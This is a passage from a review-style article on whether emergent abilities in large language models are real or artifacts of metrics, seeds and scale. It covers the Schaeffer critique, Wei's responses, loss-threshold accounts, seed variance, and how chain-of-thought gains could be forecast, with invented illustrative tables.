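The 2022 paper also measured LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance, which supports the critique. But on the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve bent at the same model size where the scores jumped. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), a blog post replying to critics, Wei argues that the large kink in the loss curve for one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, would have been hard to predict.

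On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones as the models grew, because larger models assigned fewer extremely low probabilities. Accuracy rose substantially only once the probabilities of right and wrong options moved apart. A lower loss on the right answer therefore doesn't always mean a model is better at choosing it. One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so a single answer changed the score by about three percentage points.

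Wei and colleagues then rescored three writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an output shares with a reference answer. All three tasks still showed jumps.

However, a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it depends on matching sequences of four words. The rescoring shows that exact match is not the only cause of the jumps, but not whether they would still appear under a linear metric.

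### Objections to the new metrics

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. By their count, an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000.

Popular accounts of the critique make it easy to confuse edit distance with numerical closeness. Quanta Magazine explains partial credit by saying that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, a comparison based on numerical closeness. Edit distance ignores this closeness. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 is off by one but has every digit wrong. The distinction matters less for the critique's main purpose, which is to find out whether the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly.

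Wei objects to any partial credit for arithmetic, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei accepts that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict when exact match will rise, but in 2023 had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Berti and colleagues also criticize the graphs made with more test data, which show accuracy improving smoothly. Their vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. This helps show that small models score above zero. But for longer answers, accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, a difference that anyone relying on the answers would notice.

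Finally, they consider the emergence score too strict. According to Berti and colleagues, the critique counted only scores above 100 as emergent. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score just 8.5:

(90 − 5) ÷ 10 = 8.5

If the accuracies were 5%, 5.5%, 6% and 90%, the score would be 170. The measure therefore depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. This objection does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from Wei's hand-labeled list.

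### Tasks in which every step must be right

Barak accepts that many jumps disappear under other metrics but doesn't conclude that all of them are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several things right in a row, so all-or-nothing scoring matches what counts as success on them. Researchers may not know in advance how to split such a task into simpler parts, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not tell them which new tasks it will solve.

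Compounding errors cannot explain every steep curve, though. Hu and colleagues derived essentially the same formula for success as Schaeffer's team, and proved that combining several steps that each follow this formula cannot make progress accelerate beyond what the formula predicts. Progress is fast while the easy steps improve, but the hardest step eventually slows it.

Yet they found that progress did accelerate in this sense on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether models can pick up unusual patterns from examples. They suggest that a model may have several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that improves faster may take over as the model grows. They tested this idea only by fitting curves. Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so a curve can look gradual and still rise faster than the formula allows.

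### Compounding errors in a chain of thought

Schaeffer and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought prompting in their language experiments. Their formula carries over if p stands for the chance of getting a reasoning step right instead of a token. The example below is invented and assumes that steps succeed independently. Models of every size solve 10% of the problems when they answer directly, while a chain of thought has to get five steps right:

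| Chance p that a step is right | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 17 | +7 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 33 | +23 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59 | +49 |

The gain becomes positive at p ≈ 0.63 without any sudden change in the model, because smooth progress on each step is enough to turn a loss into a gain. The gain's change of sign is still real, since a user would get more right answers by asking for them directly at p = 0.5 but by asking for the reasoning at p = 0.8. Giving partial credit for correct steps would show the small model's progress but would not improve its final answers.

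Wei's blog post presents chain of thought as an example of a qualitative change, in which small models get confused during long reasoning and larger ones reason more reliably. In the invented example, a gradual change produces the same result. How p changes with model size determines which description fits real models. The 2022 paper notes that compounding errors would not explain a sudden improvement in the steps themselves.

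The assumption that direct-answer accuracy stays flat is realistic for some tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested 25 open models on problems that require tracking a series of swaps. With four or more swaps, direct-answer accuracy stayed at chance for every model that could do the task with a chain of thought, up to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, however, the direct-answer scores of the 2022 models also rose with size.

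The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is less realistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, without writing out any reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 steps. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though models trained to reason largely avoided this effect.

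In a reasoning test that required models to track a changing state, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. In a chain with no mistakes, every step follows a correct one, so only the lower rate applies, and five steps would all succeed about 85% of the time. Models can also notice a mistake and recover, so this calculation may underestimate how often they reach the right answer.

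Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for compounding errors in real models. Their questions took up to seven steps and involved Korean holidays, ages and forms of address. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a threshold, which the researchers put at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and then rose sharply. However, the usual estimate for Qwen 2.5 14B, the first model they place above the threshold, is only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

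They then fitted a straight line to the smaller models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the larger models' accuracy at every step except the last. Son and colleagues suspect that errors had built up by then, since the last step in one set of questions was a simple division. They expect that splitting the tasks into smaller steps would remove the jump, but they did not test this. Each set also had only 50 questions, too few to distinguish an accuracy of 1% from zero.

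## Later tests of whether the jumps are sharp and predictable

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they have learned if one trained on far more text. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues therefore compared models by pre-training loss, their cross-entropy loss on the training text. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

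On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, MMLU, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam similar to MMLU. Berti and colleagues call the improvement after that point abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that scores climbed gradually. Their curves bend at the threshold, which is weaker evidence of suddenness than a jump.

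### What changes when loss replaces size

At any given loss, the three models scored about the same regardless of size. When the researchers plotted the scores against training computation instead, the models followed separate curves on most tasks. Loss therefore predicted a model's performance better than training computation did.

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold, L is the loss and a score of 0 stands for guessing, then:

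score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Together these give the smallest model that has the ability:

threshold size = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training text lowers L∞, so a smaller model can reach the same loss. If α were 0.5, doubling the gap between η and L∞ would cut the threshold size to a quarter. This could explain why size thresholds from 2022 did not hold for later models, which were trained on much more text.

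Replacing model size with loss on the axis cannot remove a bend, however. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so a curve that bends at some loss also bends at the corresponding size. The new axis does put models of different sizes on one curve.

Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2022, plotting MMLU scores for two model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, against perplexity, another way of expressing loss. The 7-billion-parameter model in each family scored at chance. The next size up was 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, so the plots could not show what happened in between. Testing models repeatedly during training fills in such gaps.

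### Continuous metrics and the threshold

Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect skill. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, a much better score, although neither model uses the question. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing, and the models reached them only after passing the threshold.

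They accepted only exact answers on GSM8K and did not try continuous metrics there, so the flat part of that curve could still come from small errors compounding, as the 2023 critique described. They also tested GSM8K only with chain-of-thought prompts, so they measured scores but not how much the prompts improved them.

Knowing the threshold would make forecasting easier, because loss is predictable, but nobody can identify the threshold until a model has crossed it. The researchers trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all scored close to chance on the four tasks. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

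Models with almost the same loss can still differ in ability. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further, one on text in a new language and the other on a mixture with 20% English. The copies reached almost the same loss in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, only the copy trained on the mixture showed a jump, of eight points. Berti and colleagues think this contradicts the loss account, but it does so only partly, because Du's team made its claim for models trained on the same data.

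### Why some tasks need a larger model

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of which skills only larger models learn while overall loss falls smoothly. They study a simplified network that learns several tasks at once, each made up of features. A feature's value is the task's share of the data multiplied by the feature's importance for that task. They prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable ones.

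Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and each has four features with an importance of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features score 7.2, 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9, while the rare task's best feature scores 0.8. A network with room for four features therefore learns only the common task's, and one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. Overall loss falls with each added feature, but the rare task's loss doesn't fall until the fifth.

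In experiments, small networks briefly learned a rare task after seeing an example, but lost it as they trained on common tasks. Larger networks kept what they had learned until the next example. Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. This supports the idea that size itself matters, at least for a given mix of data. It does not show that learning is abrupt, because performance on a task with many features can improve gradually. The experiments also did not measure how much the models gained from chain of thought.

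### What a different random seed can do

Each point on a graph of scores against model size usually comes from one training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed. In their main experiment, they trained models on addition problems up to length 35 and then tested them on problems of length 40. They varied the number of layers and the layer width separately, and trained 200 models at each size. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250.

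At many sizes, some models handled the longer problems well and others mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. But the share of models that scored above 20% rose gradually for the most part, and so did the average score of those models.

An invented example shows how one run per size can then produce a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five sizes:

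| Size | Chance of success (%) | Average score over many runs (%) | One possible series of single runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 47.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 64.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 81.5 | 90 |

The average rises by 17 points with each increase in size, while the single runs jump by 85 points between the third and fourth sizes. With these chances, about 57% of such series would show exactly one jump from failure to success. Most of the rest would go up and down. Someone who repeated the whole series could easily find the jump at a different size.

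Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their real data. On the counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line, with the same training data and settings. They picked these two seeds as extremes, and a seed has no consistent meaning across model sizes, so the curves show the range of outcomes rather than a typical one.

### Why the clusters survived a continuous metric

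The first results used exact match, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether the metric had caused the two groups. For each problem, they took the model's highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged these losses over all problems. The models still fell into two groups on this error score, which changes continuously with their probabilities.

Some models had learned a way of adding that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few had an intermediate level of skill, so rescoring could not fill the gap between the groups. The 2023 critique concerns gradual progress within each model, whereas these experiments found that how often training succeeds changes gradually.

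One change on the addition task was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No model could solve the longer problems until models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the parallel units within a layer). The researchers see this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only well above it, so a single series of runs would probably have placed the threshold too high.

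On the counting task, a smaller share of models learned the task as the network got wider over part of the range. Average accuracy also fell, even though the models that did learn the task kept improving.

The team could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times. Instead, they reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values in the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or better. The smaller model's split also appeared in the loss.

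The scores in this experiment overstate how much the two groups differ in knowledge. A score near 0% is far below what guessing would achieve, so it means the model didn't give a usable answer. The two groups differ mainly in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format.

A grammar experiment gave a clearer case of two competing skills. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. One rule uses sentence structure to find the main clause's auxiliary verb and moves it to the front, while the other moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored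 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

All of these results are task scores, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure chain-of-thought gains. The gains reported in 2022 came from one trained model at each size, so nobody knows how much the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's 20-point gain on GSM8K would have changed with another random seed.

### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Sun and Wang (2025) looked for sharp transitions in a much larger set of finished models. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and 4,569 models on six harder ones, including BBH. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size.

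Smooth curves can still be hard to extrapolate, though. Some of the curves were wavy or U-shaped. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable above about 84 billion parameters, and scores declined on three of them.

Pooling different families could hide sharp transitions. If ten families each jumped from 25% to 65% on a benchmark, but at ten different sizes, the pooled average would rise by only four points at each of those sizes and look gradual. Averaging over seeds can hide jumps in the same way. Sun and Wang's statistical model allowed for differences between architectures, but if it did so only by moving whole curves up or down, it could not line up jumps that happened at different sizes. The model also fitted smooth curves, which tend to round off steps.

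Their result is better evidence against a common threshold. If models in every family gained an ability at the same size, pooling them would make the jump easier to see. The analysis does not measure the gain from chain of thought, because the leaderboard scores do not compare each model with and without it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023) instead attributed the apparent jumps to in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, and almost all of the 2022 tests supplied such examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which depended on memory, and a test of the grammar of made-up words.

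This would reduce many separate emergent abilities to one general skill, but that skill's growth might still not be smooth or predictable. Lu's team also compared task scores rather than chain-of-thought gains. Their account fits the chain-of-thought prompting of 2022 better than it fits newer models, which write out their steps on GSM8K without being given examples.

### Looking for a mechanism inside the model

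David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that no curve of scores can show whether an ability is emergent. In complexity science, emergence means that a system has reorganized, whether abruptly or gradually, so that a simpler description predicts its behavior. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses pressure and other bulk properties to predict how water flows, without following each molecule.

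They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organization.
- The system changes rapidly at a critical point, as in a phase transition.
- The model uses compressed internal representations.
- It discovers new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- Abilities from one task carry over to others.

By this standard, a jump can be real without being emergent. A computer program may work only once its last part is in place, and Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence. They also warn against treating model scale like temperature in a phase transition, because temperature is one number, whereas scale stands for billions of parameters and a huge body of text.

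Berti and colleagues present no new measurements, but they describe work by other researchers who have started to look for mechanisms. Yang and colleagues (2025) found parts of language models that turn words into abstract variables, apply a pattern to these variables and turn the result back into words. The mechanism appeared in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of it and did poorly on the tasks, which were short pattern puzzles. GPT-2 is also much older, so its training data may matter as much as its size. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the mechanism makes chain of thought useful.

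### Forecasting scores and gains

An average score can stay flat because two trends cancel out. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The overall score took off when scores on the easy questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo therefore fit separate curves to easy and hard questions and use both to forecast the overall score. Berti and colleagues report that this method forecast task scores better than a standard S-shaped curve did on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of Persian questions.

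Forecasting the chain-of-thought gain is harder because it is the difference between two scores, and errors in either forecast affect it. The 2022 results on GSM8K allow a rough check in hindsight. PaLM's gain was −0.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 20.3 at 62 billion. On a logarithmic scale of size, a straight line through these points rises by 23.7 points for every tenfold increase, which gives a forecast for the largest PaLM:

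20.3 + 23.7 × log₁₀(540 / 62) ≈ 42.6 points

The actual gain was 39.0. The same method is less accurate for LaMDA. Extending the line through the gains at 8 and 68 billion parameters predicts 3.8 points at 137 billion, about half the actual 7.8. Each line is based on only two data points, so the accurate forecast for PaLM may be luck. Both forecasts also rely on a model that already benefited from chain of thought. The result from the 8-billion-parameter PaLM alone did not indicate that the gain would become positive.

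In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Their method summarizes each model's results on standard benchmarks in a few measures of general capability, and assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from weaker models' results. They also used the method to forecast how much chain of thought would help as models improved.

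Such a forecast gives the expected gain for a model of a given capability. A developer predicting the gain for a future model also has to estimate how capable it will be. Changes in training can also change the relationship between capability and gain. For example, a curve fitted to models that reason only when prompted may not hold for models trained to reason by default.
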